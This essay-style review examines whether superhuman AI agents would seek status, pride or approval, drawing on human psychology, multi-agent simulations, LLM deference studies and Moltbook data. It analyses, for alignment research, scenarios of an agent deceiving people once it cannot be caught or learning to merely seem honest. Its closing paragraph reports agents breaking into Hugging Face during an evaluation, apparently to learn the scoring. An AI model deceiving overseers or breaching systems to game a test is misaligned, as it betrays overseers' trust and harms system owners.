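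### Why people might drop out of the comparison

The people in these studies lived among people who were roughly their equals. Nobody has studied comparison in a mind that has no equals, so any claim about whom a superhuman agent would compare itself with is conjecture.

If similarity mattered to the agent as it does to people, it might stop comparing itself with us because our abilities would be so far below its own. A preference for comparing upward, which people also have, could have the same effect, because no person would be above the agent. It might compare itself with its programmers while it was still learning from them and lose interest once it had overtaken them, much as the business graduates seem to have moved on from their classmates. Researchers who had tested only the weaker agent would then be wrong about whom the stronger one wanted to beat.

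A superhuman agent could still be similar to people in ways other than ability. If it learned from human writing and spoke human languages, it would resemble people more than it resembled anything else on Earth, apart from other AIs. It could also win every contest but be less loved than some people. If it cared about being loved, it might envy a popular nurse more than a chess champion.

If the agent didn't compare itself with people, it would have no reason to humiliate them or hold back the talented ones, which are some of the worst things a status-seeker does. But it could still harm them, just as people kill millions of bacteria when they clean a sink without seeing them as rivals. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that an AGI could leave humans out of its "moral circle", the set of beings whose welfare it cares about, and be as indifferent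 to them as most people are to bacteria.

Whether people would be safe or neglected depends on whether the agent had another reason to care about them. Parents love their toddlers without competing with them, and something like Byrnes's Sympathy Reward might give an agent a similar reason to care about people. If the agent had treated people well only to stand high among them, it would stop once it no longer compared itself with them.

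### Possible reference groups

Rivals and audience are often different people. Tennis players rank themselves against each other but want applause from the crowd. In a sorority, the members are both rivals and audience to each other. People might be neither rivals nor an audience to a superhuman agent.

| Whom it measures itself by | How it could rise | What people would be | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
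| All humans | Improve, or keep people down | Rivals, and perhaps also the audience | It stops people from becoming more capable |
| Its developers | Outdo them, or impress them more than anyone else does | The developers are rivals or audience, and everyone else is a bystander | It holds the developers back, or serves them at everyone else's expense |
| Rival AIs | Gain resources, or damage the others | Bystanders, unless the AIs compete for human admiration | People get hurt in the contest |
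| Its own copies | Gain resources, or delete the others | Mostly bystanders | An evenly matched contest goes on indefinitely |
| Its past self | Break its own records | Bystanders | It uses up land and energy that people need |
| Imagined judges | Do what it thinks they would admire | Bystanders, or beneficiaries if the judges value kindness | The judges have bad standards, or the agent flatters itself |

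If the agent compared itself with all humans, it would already be first. It might get little from a bigger lead, since most of the Californians who learned they were ahead were no happier. The professors are an exception, and so are the people in Anderson and Hildreth's survey who would accept less respect to outrank others. But the low earners were upset to learn they were behind, so an agent like them might react badly to anything that threatened its position, such as a drug that made people much cleverer.

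By the same reasoning, the AI in second place might be more dangerous than the one in first. AI agents already show signs of reacting to votes from other agents. If several AIs competed for people's admiration, people would have some influence over them, as voters have over rival politicians.

Copies are as similar to the agent as anything could be, so Festinger's claim suggests that it would compare itself with them most. This is worrying because, in a rivalry between copies, neither side could expect a quick victory. But the agent might equally treat a copy's success as its own, as football fans do when their team wins. We can't tell from the human evidence which is more likely, because no human has ever been copied.

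Competing with one's past self looks more peaceful than competing with others, since everyone can win at once. But like the chair-maker, the agent could always want to go further, and it might need people's land to do it. It could also improve in small steps, which would leave it more records to break. The pole-vaulter Sergey Bubka, who earned bonuses for world records, often beat his own by a single centimetre. People might find it easier to live with an agent that improved at that rate.

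An agent couldn't manipulate an imagined judge the way it could a real audience. Byrnes points out that some people care how they would look to a cartoon character or to Jesus, and that this doesn't lead anyone to brainwash the cartoon character, who doesn't exist. But the agent could distort the judge, because it would be the one doing the imagining. In a dialogue Byrnes writes between his pessimistic and optimistic sides, the pessimist mentions fans who write stories in which their hero compliments them, and the optimist replies that this is very uncommon. An agent could deceive itself less obviously, by gradually coming to imagine a judge who liked whatever it was already doing. A judge with well-known written views would be harder to distort, although people on both sides of many wars have claimed that Jesus supported them.

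Researchers could look for an artificial agent's reference group much as the Californian economists did with people, by giving it access to everybody's scores and seeing whose it looked up. They would have to make sure the scores were useless for the agent's task, and repeat the test as the agent became more capable.

### Choosing whose approval counts

Most people care more about what their boss thinks of them than about what a passer-by thinks. In a 2025 update to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes suggests that how much we want someone's approval depends on how important and high-stakes they seem to us, and more specifically on whether dealing with them causes physiological arousal. He previously thought it depended on how much we admired them. This is a hypothesis about the brain, not an experimental result.

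If programmers copied that mechanism exactly, an agent might care less about human approval as it became stronger, because people could do less to help or harm it. Yet people would need it to behave well even more as its strength grew.

Programmers wouldn't have to copy it exactly. Parents can't choose which friends their teenagers admire, but Byrnes suggests that programmers could choose whose approval the agent wanted, using software that recognises particular people on video. Those people would then matter to the agent whether or not they had any power over it.

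Byrnes is much less hopeful about controlling how the agent would win approval. Suppose the programmers choose a man called Hugh. Sometimes Hugh approves because the agent has been honest, and sometimes because it has only seemed honest. His approval is common to all these occasions, so the agent learns to pursue it. Byrnes also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts straight away to how the agent comes across. Byrnes expects this to produce something like an ordinary status drive, in an agent willing to lie, cheat and steal to impress Hugh, or to change what impresses him if it could. He would rather produce honesty by building on a dislike of confusion, but he would still keep some desire for real people's approval because it also has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness.

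Choosing Hugh would have other consequences that the programmers might not intend. His wife, his friends and any other AI he liked would become the agent's rivals for his approval. Hugh could become the most powerful person in history, because an agent that could win every contest would be trying to please him. The programmers would also need to arrange in advance for someone to take his place when he died.

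They could avoid some of this by choosing a large, changing group, such as a thousand adults drawn by lot each year. No single member would have Hugh's power, and the group would outlive all of them. But its members would disagree about what deserved approval, and an agent that wanted all of them to think well of it might learn to tell each one something different.

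## Whether pride, shame and norm-following need a status drive

If an agent could learn to respect norms without wanting approval, designers wouldn't have to choose whose approval it wants, or worry about Hugh or his rivals. Whether this is possible depends on where pride, shame and respect for norms come from in people. In one theory, status is an inborn goal that explains all three. Byrnes thinks a simpler reward produces all three alongside status-seeking. Others think people learn norms from approval, punishment and culture, without any special drive.

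### Status as the goal behind everything else

Byrnes reports in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that many people in his professional circles explain much of human behaviour as status-seeking. On this view, a man who returns a lost wallet does it to be known as honest, pride is the feeling of rising in other people's eyes, and shame is the feeling of sinking. If the man sincerely says he doesn't care about his reputation, its proponents answer that self-deception also helps people win prestige. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

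In an online dispute about AI safety, one participant argued that natural selection had done surprisingly well at aligning people with status. People pursue status through careers that no ancestor could have imagined, and they adapt easily when the marks of status change, so they don't seem to be chasing a fixed list of sights and sounds. Natural selection did less well at aligning people with leaving descendants. People invented condoms, and a man who finds a woman attractive doesn't usually stop when he learns that she is infertile. If natural selection could direct a brain's planning toward something as abstract as status, perhaps programmers could do the same with a goal they chose.

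Critics replied that natural selection never aimed at status. If training accidentally gave an AI a steady desire for paperclips, nobody would call that successful alignment. This seems right, and it removes most of the reassurance for programmers, who need to choose the AI's goal rather than discover it afterwards.

Byrnes doubted that people have a single goal of status. A boy may want to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner without any idea that connects the two. His brain may simply mark each future as desirable, just as a caveman could want both meat and vegetables without a general concept of eating. Another participant complained that status explains too much, since a man gains status with his friends if he sees them instead of working, and at the office if he works. The theory still predicts that people will mostly avoid the many things that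 would lower their status, but so does any theory on which people like being liked.

### How Approval Reward would work

Byrnes's alternative starts with a feeling in somebody else's head. Suppose Carol admires Doris.

1. Doris feels pleased while she is thinking about Carol or talking to her. Carol's brain treats this as a reward, and it would treat Doris's displeasure as a punishment. The effect is strongest if Carol sees Doris as both a friend and important.
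2. Carol learns what gets this reward. She seeks credit and avoids blame, tries to make Doris like her in general, and behaves in ways that Doris thinks proper. An observer would call some of this status-seeking and some of it norm-following.
3. Carol finds that she can get a faint version of the reward by imagining Doris's reaction. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.
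4. If Doris likes baggy jeans, Carol feels a little proud when she puts on a pair alone in her bedroom. Shame would presumably work the same way in reverse.
5. When Carol thinks about what sort of person she is, she partly sees herself from outside, so the desires that her friends admire come to feel like her real ones. If they love the outdoors and think reading is embarrassing, she will see an evening with a book as a lapse. With bookish friends, she might feel that way about a walk.

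Step 3 matters most for an agent without equals, because it lets approval influence behaviour when nobody is watching.

Byrnes admits that his theory and the status theory predict nearly the same behaviour. Suppose Carol enjoys bringing Doris good news. According to the status theory, she enjoys it because Doris will think more highly of her in future, whereas Byrnes thinks she enjoys it because Doris is happy with her now. The theories should make different predictions when approval can't last. A man may enjoy his grandmother's delight at seeing him even though her dementia will make her forget the visit within the hour. That fits Byrnes's theory better, although the man may just be glad that she is happy.

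Byrnes now treats the drive to feel liked or admired as part of Approval Reward rather than a separate drive. On this view, a designer couldn't remove prestige-seeking and keep pride, because both come from the same reward. The designer could still leave out the desire to be feared, which Byrnes thinks has its own brain circuit. All this is a hypothesis about groups of neurons that, as far as Byrnes knows, nobody has yet identified.

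A reader pointed out a gap in the Approval Reward explanation of norm enforcement. Approval Reward can explain why Carol punishes someone for dishonesty, since Doris will then see that Carol values honesty. But Doris will only draw that conclusion if people already punish what they dislike, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes answered that it starts with ordinary conflict. Two sisters want different dinners, one gets in the other's way, and the other gets angry. Once everybody has noticed that anger goes with disapproval, people can use anger to show what they stand for. This is plausible, but it makes norm enforcement depend on the hostile drives that Byrnes would leave out of an AI. An agent without those drives would have to learn enforcement from people who already practise it.

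### Learning norms without a special drive

Cecilia Heyes (2024) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that people learn norms mainly through the same processes that they and other animals use to learn everything else. Her main opponents think humans have inborn mental machinery for norms, but that machinery needn't involve a desire for status either. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews mention theories based on reinforcement learning, shared intentions and inborn adaptations, among others, and none of these is based on a desire for status.

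Heyes's example is a Victorian child who learns to stand when an adult enters the room. At first the child does it for smiles and attention. After many repetitions it becomes a habit, and standing up becomes pleasant in itself because it has so often been followed by smiles. The child now follows the norm for its own sake, although it has no inborn drive to stand up or to follow norms. Later, the child learns to reason about rules from adults' talk about what is allowed. Heyes thinks that children also learn guilt, shame and righteous indignation from other people.

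She does accept that some of this is inborn, saying that genetic evolution has made humans attend more to faces and voices and respond more to social rewards. The stronger response to social rewards sounds a lot like a weak form of Approval Reward, so she and Byrnes may disagree more about how much babies' inborn traits explain than about what those traits are.

Haggeo Cadenas's account needs even less. He thinks approval could become rewarding because it comes with other good things. Parents tend to give food, warmth and gentle touch when they are happy and make loud noises when they are angry, so the child learns to value the parent's happiness itself. Programmers could imitate this by pairing approval with whatever an agent already wanted. But learned rewards usually weaken when they stop predicting anything else. An agent that could take whatever it wanted would no longer need people's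 approval to get it, so its desire for approval might fade just when people most needed it to last.

*Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a reply to Heyes, asks whether her definition of normative behaviour is too generous. Female fruit flies that watch another female choose a mate of a certain colour come to prefer that colour, and the preference can spread into a local tradition. If conforming is enough to count as normative behaviour, the flies follow norms. That kind of norm-following requires no pride or shame, but people would want something else from a superhuman agent, which should keep its promises even when nobody else does.

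### Athletes, villagers and small children

In *The Spontaneous Expression of Pride and Shame* (2008), Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto tested whether people learn to show pride and shame by watching others. They analysed photographs of judo competitors at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Winners tended to raise their arms, tilt their heads back and push out their chests, while losers tended to slump and narrow their chests. Athletes blind from birth did much the same. Sighted losers from the most individualistic cultures showed less shame, which suggests they had learned to hide it.

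These results are good evidence that people can produce displays of pride and shame without having seen them, but weaker evidence about motives. Slumping after a defeat isn't the same as wanting to be honest, and a judo match is closer to a contest for dominance than to a test of character. The results count against the idea that pride and shame come entirely from culture, though children could still learn what to be proud or ashamed of. The results also fit the status theory and Approval Reward equally well.

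In *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride* (2017), Daniel Sznycer and colleagues asked people in 16 countries how highly they would think of someone with various traits and achievements, and asked others how proud they would feel if these were their own. The two sets of ratings matched closely. A similar study of shame in 15 small-scale societies, *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame* (2018), found that people would be most ashamed of whatever would make others think worst of them.

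Pride and shame seem to follow other people's opinions very closely, as Byrnes's theory predicts. Sznycer thinks they evolved to do this, but people could instead learn it over years of childhood from what their neighbours praise and condemn.

Theresa Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues (2018) report a more worrying result in *The True Trigger of Shame*. Their participants played a game in which everyone could contribute to a common pot. The experimenters then decided at random whether to tell each participant that the others wanted to keep playing with them or that they didn't. Those who were told they had been rejected felt more ashamed, and even the most generous contributors among them tended to feel ashamed. Contributing too little didn't increase shame. An agent with only this kind of shame would have no reason to feel ashamed of a wrong that nobody discovered.

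Children care about norms from an early age. Three-year-olds object when a puppet plays a game differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish someone who divides things unfairly between other people. Heyes replies that behavior can appear early without being inborn. To show that it is inborn, we would have to show that children know more than they could have learned by then, and adults constantly reveal their attitudes through tone of voice and casual remarks. She also cites research in which children aged four to thirteen heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music, and disapproved of a member who listened to another. Children born with machinery for moral rules shouldn't so easily mistake what is common for what is right. All three theories can explain why children start early, so the early start doesn't help much in choosing between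 them.

### Artificial agents that punish one another

Computer simulations can show what is enough to produce norms, because programmers know which rewards they put in. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put learning agents in a world with a poisonous berry. The poison acted slowly, so the agents had trouble working out what was making them ill. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished it. They did better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because this gave them more practice at enforcing rules.

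The researchers had written those taboos themselves. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) let norms emerge instead. In one of its games, agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and a berry grew faster the more common its colour was. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. Everyone gained if they agreed on a colour, but each agent would rather eat than plant. Agents could also "zap" each other. A zap froze its target for a while, and a second one soon afterwards cost the target 10 points.

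Each agent saw a record of every zap and learned to predict which behaviour the group would punish. It also got an extra reward, which depended on that prediction:

- +α if it zapped someone whom the group would probably punish
- −β if it zapped someone whom the group would probably leave alone
- 0 if it didn't zap anyone

In the main experiments, β was twice α. If α were 1, an agent that zapped eight freeloaders and one hard worker would get 8 − 2 = 6 points. Groups with this extra reward were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more from berries even after subtracting the points lost to zaps. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

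Such agents have a built-in desire to punish as the group punishes, although people sometimes describe them as learning norms from punishment alone. But they have no desire for rank or admiration, so the experiment shows that a group can develop and enforce norms without a status drive.

The experiment doesn't show that the agents have anything like pride. They plant berries because freeloaders get zapped, and the extra reward, α, applies only to punishing others. An agent immune to zaps would have no reason to plant, but it would still earn α for each freeloader it zapped, so it would punish others for freeloading while freeloading itself. We should expect roughly the same from a superhuman agent that learned norms this way and then became too strong for anyone to punish.

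### When nobody can find out

In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly calls a norm internalised when someone wants to follow it even if the incentives change. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only where there are police has not internalised it. Kelly lists several possible sources of this motivation, including anger, disgust, a tendency to imitate, and a basic motivation specific to norms, but he leaves the question open.

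*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* treats the difference as one of degree and suggests measuring how much someone's compliance depends on outside rewards. An agent's honesty would seem mostly internal if the agent told the truth 98 per cent of the time when people could check and 97 per cent when they couldn't, but not if the second figure were 40 per cent.

People seem to uphold norms in private less than laboratory studies suggest. Participants will often pay to punish a stranger for breaking a norm, even if the stranger will never know about it, but the experimenter is still watching them. Heyes cites studies in more natural settings, where people rarely pay to punish wrongs done to others when nobody is looking. Still, many of the Hadza who could secretly take a campmate's food gave some away instead, so some people do show restraint in private.

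In Byrnes's *Notes*, a pessimist and an optimist argue about whether an agent would keep following norms once it couldn't be caught, a question Byrnes went back and forth on for a long time. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him because getting caught seems at least slightly possible. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence could find lies whose exposure was practically inconceivable, and then nothing would hold it back. In the pessimist's view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people with similar amounts of power, who can catch and shame one another.

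The optimist asks Byrnes to look more closely at what he fears. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public if he is confident he is right, even when he knows the person will think less of him. He seems to fear failing to be honest and correct, because he takes pride in being both. He fears this most in public, but also in private.

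The pessimist replies that pride like this needs occasional contact with reality, and that people start to behave badly or strangely when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had a great deal of power in Singapore for thirty years and, he says, stayed fairly sane and humble. This is a weak counterexample, since the optimist grants that Lee's power wasn't absolute. Byrnes concludes that some such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if something sets them up in the right way. He says fear of exposure isn't enough, because an agent that merely dislikes risk will wait until it has a really good plan.

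The optimist's best evidence is one man's introspection, and people are often wrong about why they behave well. But the distinction between pride and fear of being caught matters, because experience should weaken the fear faster. If an agent's estimate of its chance of being caught fell by a tenth with each undetected lie, fifty lies would take it from one in two to about one in 400. Pride doesn't depend on that estimate, though it could weaken for other reasons.

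Byrnes describes one such reason as a dilemma. If an agent's sense of what counts as honest keeps changing in response to people's reactions, the agent may eventually learn to value whatever gets the right reaction. If that sense stops changing, it may no longer fit the world once the agent has new ideas and technologies. Byrnes dislikes both options and leans towards letting the learning continue.

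The berry-planting agents faced a small version of this problem. After 50 million training steps, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped them from updating their idea of what the group punishes. In a second game without this freeze, the group's earnings rose sharply early on and then fell back. The researchers couldn't establish why, but the agents may have forgotten that a behaviour was bad once it had disappeared. Freezing worked well in a game whose world never changed much, but an agent transforming the real world would be in a harder position.

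### Two routes to pride in a virtue

If designers have to rely on pride, they need to know how an agent would come to take pride in honesty rather than in, say, the size of its data centres. Byrnes sees two ways this could happen and illustrates them with Bob, a proud wine connoisseur.

On the person-first route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. He learns about it to please them, then feels proud when he imagines their reaction. This route has the flaw Byrnes saw in choosing Hugh, because Bob can get the same admiration by merely seeming to know about wine.

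On the desire-first route, Bob simply loves drinking wine. That could lead to pride in two ways. He may come to admire other enthusiasts because they talk about something he finds exciting, and then want to be the sort of person they would admire. Or his pleasure may affect his sense of how he looks to others, so that being a wine lover seems impressive to him whatever they actually think. As an example of the second, Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult watches and says he still doesn't care, but the boy beams anyway.

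Byrnes used to explain this second way as a mistaken belief that other people share our tastes. That would be a poor foundation for an AI's character, because a clever agent would soon correct the mistake. He now leans towards explaining it by some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which might persist even in a mind that knew what others liked. He is unsure about this and says it matters a lot.

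He hopes that an agent with an inborn dislike of confusion would come to take pride in understanding things, and then in being honest and clear with other people. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty himself. The step from understanding to honesty seems the weakest to me. A good poker player hates being unsure of the other players' cards, but she also takes pride in misleading them about her own. Wanting to know the truth helps with almost any goal, including deceiving people, so an agent needs some other motive to want others to know it too.

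Byrnes also suggests that people take pride in compassion because they learn how good it is to have compassionate people around. An agent that nobody could hurt would have less reason to learn this, unless it learned it while still weak. Byrnes's optimist doesn't deny that the scheme sounds convoluted, and the pessimist calls it terrifying to rely on it through huge changes in power and technology.

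Nobody has shown that either route works in a machine. A first test could use something like the berry game. Researchers could give some agents a reward for rank, some a version of Approval Reward, and others no social reward beyond the zaps. Once each group had settled on a norm, the researchers could make one member immune to punishment, hide its actions from the rest, and measure how long it kept planting. If the agents with Approval Reward kept planting longest, the researchers would still need to find out whether those agents took pride in planting or were just slow to notice that nobody could see them.

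## Hierarchy and status-seeking in today's artificial agents

Artificial agents can form a dominance hierarchy without being rewarded for rank. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained small groups of agents to play a simple game for points, and the agents settled into dominant and subordinate roles.

### How a hierarchy can form without a status drive

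The game was Chicken, which works like the hawk-dove game in Hooper's model of bullies and levellers. Here, two doves score 0 each, and two hawks lose 10 each. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 5 and the dove loses 2. A player who expects a hawk should therefore play dove and lose 2 instead of 10, while a player who expects a dove should play hawk.

If the opponent plays hawk with probability p, playing hawk earns 5(1 − p) − 10p on average and playing dove earns −2p. Hawk is the better choice when p is below 5/13, or about 38 per cent. Small differences can therefore grow, because an agent learns to play hawk more often against an opponent that plays it slightly less, and the opponent then learns to play hawk even less.

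Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations of six agents. In each round, the agents played in random pairs, and each agent saw only its opponent's identity number. Their scores were their only reward. In pair after pair, one agent came to play hawk and the other dove.

The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. That is surprisingly few, because six agents form 15 pairs, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible patterns of who dominates whom, and all but 720 of them contain a cycle. One possible reason is that each agent used the same neural network against every opponent, so learning to play hawk against one may have made it bolder against the others, a kind of winner effect.

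Which agent ranked highest seems to have been mostly luck. Drawing each population's ranking at random from the 720 rankings without cycles would produce about 245 different rankings on average, which is close to the observed number.

The rules of the game also favoured hierarchy. A hawk and a dove score 3 between them, while two doves score nothing, so a pair with a settled winner scores more in total than a pair that always plays dove. Two agents that took turns playing hawk would average 1.5 points each, but these agents couldn't see earlier rounds, so they couldn't tell whose turn it was. In a strict ranking of six agents, the top agent averages 5 points a round and the bottom one loses 2. The bottom agent would be better off if everyone played dove, but if it alone stops yielding, it loses 10.

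When the researchers scrambled the identity numbers, the hierarchies weakened. They also moved some trained agents into groups of untrained ones. In groups with two trained agents and four untrained ones, the untrained agents typically reproduced about 80 per cent of the old group's dominance relationships among themselves, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The trained agents kept playing hawk against any agent whose number had belonged to a subordinate in the old group, so an untrained agent with that number soon learned to yield.

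The hierarchies also resembled those of mice in that cycles seldom involved the top or bottom rank. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the learning speed that gave the closest match.

These agents pursued points, and rank happened to bring points. An agent with no desire to outrank anyone could likewise end up dominating people because it was useful, as the argument about power as a means predicts. But luck could decide which of Rachum's agents dominated because they could all hurt one another equally. A superhuman agent would lose nothing by fighting a person. If it gained 5 whether or not the person yielded, hawk would always be its best choice, and luck would not affect which of them dominated.

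### Senior and junior language models

Unlike Rachum's agents, which started with no knowledge, language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about bosses and trainees. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) tested whether they would defer to rank. Two models each rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1, then saw the other's rating and could change their own. Some prompts described one model as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee.

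The table shows how often each model moved its rating towards its partner's, in about 500 trials per row. The labels are in the same order as the models.

| Models | Labels | First model moved | Second model moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Senior, junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37% | 78% |
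| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77% | 74% |

Between identical models, the labels created a clear hierarchy. They also mattered in mixed pairs, where the senior label halved the stronger model's deference. Calling the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo senior didn't put it in charge, and Barkett concludes from this that real differences in capability overrode the labels. But when the labels were equal, both models deferred about equally often, so the stronger model wasn't in charge then either.

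Both models may have deferred so much more in mixed pairs simply because they had more chances to. A model could count as deferring only if the two ratings initially differed, and two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do.

In a pilot, Barkett described the models' credentials and expertise without saying who was in charge. The gap in deference was 6 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. It grew to 35 points when the prompts specified whose judgement took precedence. Barkett therefore thinks the models were mostly following instructions.

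Both models were also small or old and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. More importantly, deference doesn't show that a model wants the senior role, and no model in the experiment had a chance to ask for that role or to give anything up to keep it.

Authority can also develop among language models without anyone assigning it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a village of 18 agents that discussed who should do which work. Over 30 rounds, some agents' proposals kept winning more acceptance than others'. Authority went to the agents that made the most proposals, while earning more made no clear difference. The link between proposals and authority may partly reflect how the researchers measured authority, since an agent that proposes nothing can't have a proposal accepted.

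Ji and colleagues had also built modules that gave the agents something like emotions, moral judgement and a sense of identity. When they removed the modules, average authority fell by 39 per cent with one language model and by 70 per cent with two others. Much of the hierarchy therefore depended on a human-like psychology the researchers had built in.

### When agents have to pay for their choices

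An agent may act out a motive when it gives up nothing by doing so. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found this with favouritism towards one's own group, in a test of eighteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents belonged to groups with arbitrary names and divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. In the twelve models with a large bias, the group's name alone was typically worth about 6 points to the insider. When the agents could keep points for themselves, the bias fell to about 2 points.

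The behaviour agents had seen in others had a larger effect. When GPT-6 Astra played with copies of itself, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But when Chen gave it an invented history in which each group favoured its own members, it gave insiders 5.6 points more than outsiders. With a history in which its own group favoured the other side, it gave outsiders 6.7 points more. An agent this conformist could seem modest in one group and status-seeking in another, so testing it in only one setting could easily mislead researchers.

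Chen also ran a test that bears more directly on status. Agents belonged to a rich, middling or poor group, and everyone's wealth was visible. Each agent could change groups for free but would keep the same wealth, so joining the rich group would bring it richer peers but no money. No agent ever moved with eight of the fifteen OpenAI models, and at most a tenth moved with six others.

This counts against a strong desire to belong to the top group. It doesn't rule out every desire for status, because the agents mostly explained that their own group had treated them well, and they might have lost future gifts by leaving. Some of the weaker models behaved very differently when a richer group invited them. With GPT-4o, 93 per cent of agents moved, which looks more like a response to being wanted than to rank.

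Agents also showed something like shame. After a member of their own group cheated, agents of all fifteen OpenAI models reported less pride, and with fourteen of those models, nearly every agent gave up a point to disavow the cheater. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents also always did this, but Claude Opus 5.5 agents never did. Giving up a point is better evidence than answering a questionnaire, although the points were worth nothing outside the game.

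### Upvotes on Moltbook

Outside the laboratory, the largest body of evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It works much like Reddit, except that agents write the posts, comment on them and vote for the ones they like, while people are meant only to watch. The votes add up to a public score called karma. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a newcomer who thought the choice was to "declare yourself god" or "write something real".

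In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed about 148,000 agents through the first month and concluded that upvotes made them post more. They measured what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60 per cent for the most popular agents and about 35 per cent for agents with very little karma.

Chance could produce much of this pattern. If an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its n posts, then on average (n − 1)/2n of its posts will come after it. That is a third for an agent with three posts and almost half for one with a hundred. The figure for unpopular agents may therefore be low only because they posted little. The 60 per cent for popular agents is more than chance would produce, but posts may have attracted more votes in the first days, when they had less competition. An agent's best post would then tend to come early,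 with most of the month still left for posting.

Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with the descriptions in their profiles. After their most upvoted post, 71 per cent of the 9,214 agents in this analysis wrote posts that were less like their profiles. Chasing approval could explain this change, but so could a craze on Moltbook for minting a digital token. Minting commands made up 96 per cent of all posts on 9 February. An agent that joined the craze would have written posts less like its profile however many upvotes it got.

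Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested the effect of votes on content more directly in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. They took ten posts by an agent, picked out the most and least successful, and checked whether its next ten were more like the successful ones. The agents' apparent movement towards their successful posts was no greater than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. An agent that craved upvotes should have learned what earned them, unless it couldn't remember or work out which posts had done well.

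The agents did object when others broke local norms. Token posts spread into 47 of 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Across all 160, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token posts, and about a third were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is a format for computer data). Some complaints came from communities that the token posts had never reached. But the agents lost nothing by complaining, and human forums are full of complaints about spam, so the agents may have been writing what people usually write there.

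### Whether Moltbook developed lasting leaders

Researchers disagree about whether a lasting hierarchy formed. Price and colleagues added up the first twelve days of activity and found that the top 1 per cent of accounts had received 97 per cent of the upvotes. The earliest quarter of posting accounts to arrive averaged 1,692 upvotes each, while the last quarter averaged 1.9. Li and colleagues instead mapped who had commented on whom separately for each day, and looked for agents at the centre of attention. A few agents stood out every day, but which ones stood out kept changing.

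Both findings can be right. Suppose 1,000 agents hold a lottery every day, and the winner gets all of that day's upvotes. After twelve days, no more than twelve agents will have any upvotes. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything. In this example it would be about 0.99, almost exactly what Price and colleagues found for upvotes, even though a different agent could have led each day.

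Two other teams found prominent agents, but each used a single snapshot, which can't show whether those agents stayed prominent. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), used data from about five days after the launch. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, by Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), describes a small, influential core of agents in a later sample of 3,050 posts. Agents' follower counts correlated more strongly with their karma (0.43) than with how much they posted (0.25).

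Daily maps can also mislead, since an agent that posts only twice a week will be missing from most of them even if its standing hasn't changed. Vote totals favour agents that joined early, which had longer to collect votes and may have had help from the platform. Many accounts weren't active long enough to hold a rank. For half of those that Price and colleagues observed, all activity fell within about two and a half minutes.

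To settle the question, researchers could follow the same agents for months and test whether an agent's rank one week predicted its rank the next, controlling for how long the agent had been on the platform and how much it posted. They would also need to measure deference, because an agent can collect many upvotes without anyone doing what it suggests.

### Whose motives the behaviour reflects

An agent on Moltbook usually has a human owner, who can choose its personality and tell it to gather followers. If it boasts, it may be expressing the owner's ambition. Price and colleagues found a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted the same cryptocurrency, which looks more like marketing than shared enthusiasm. Some accounts may not have been agents, because a security flaw suggested that Moltbook had little ability to check who ran them. Feng and colleagues cite an analysis by Ning Li,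 who concluded that people had started many of the viral episodes.

Behaviour that looks like a grab for power can also have a narrower aim. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. An agent can try hard to raise its own score without trying to outscore other agents.

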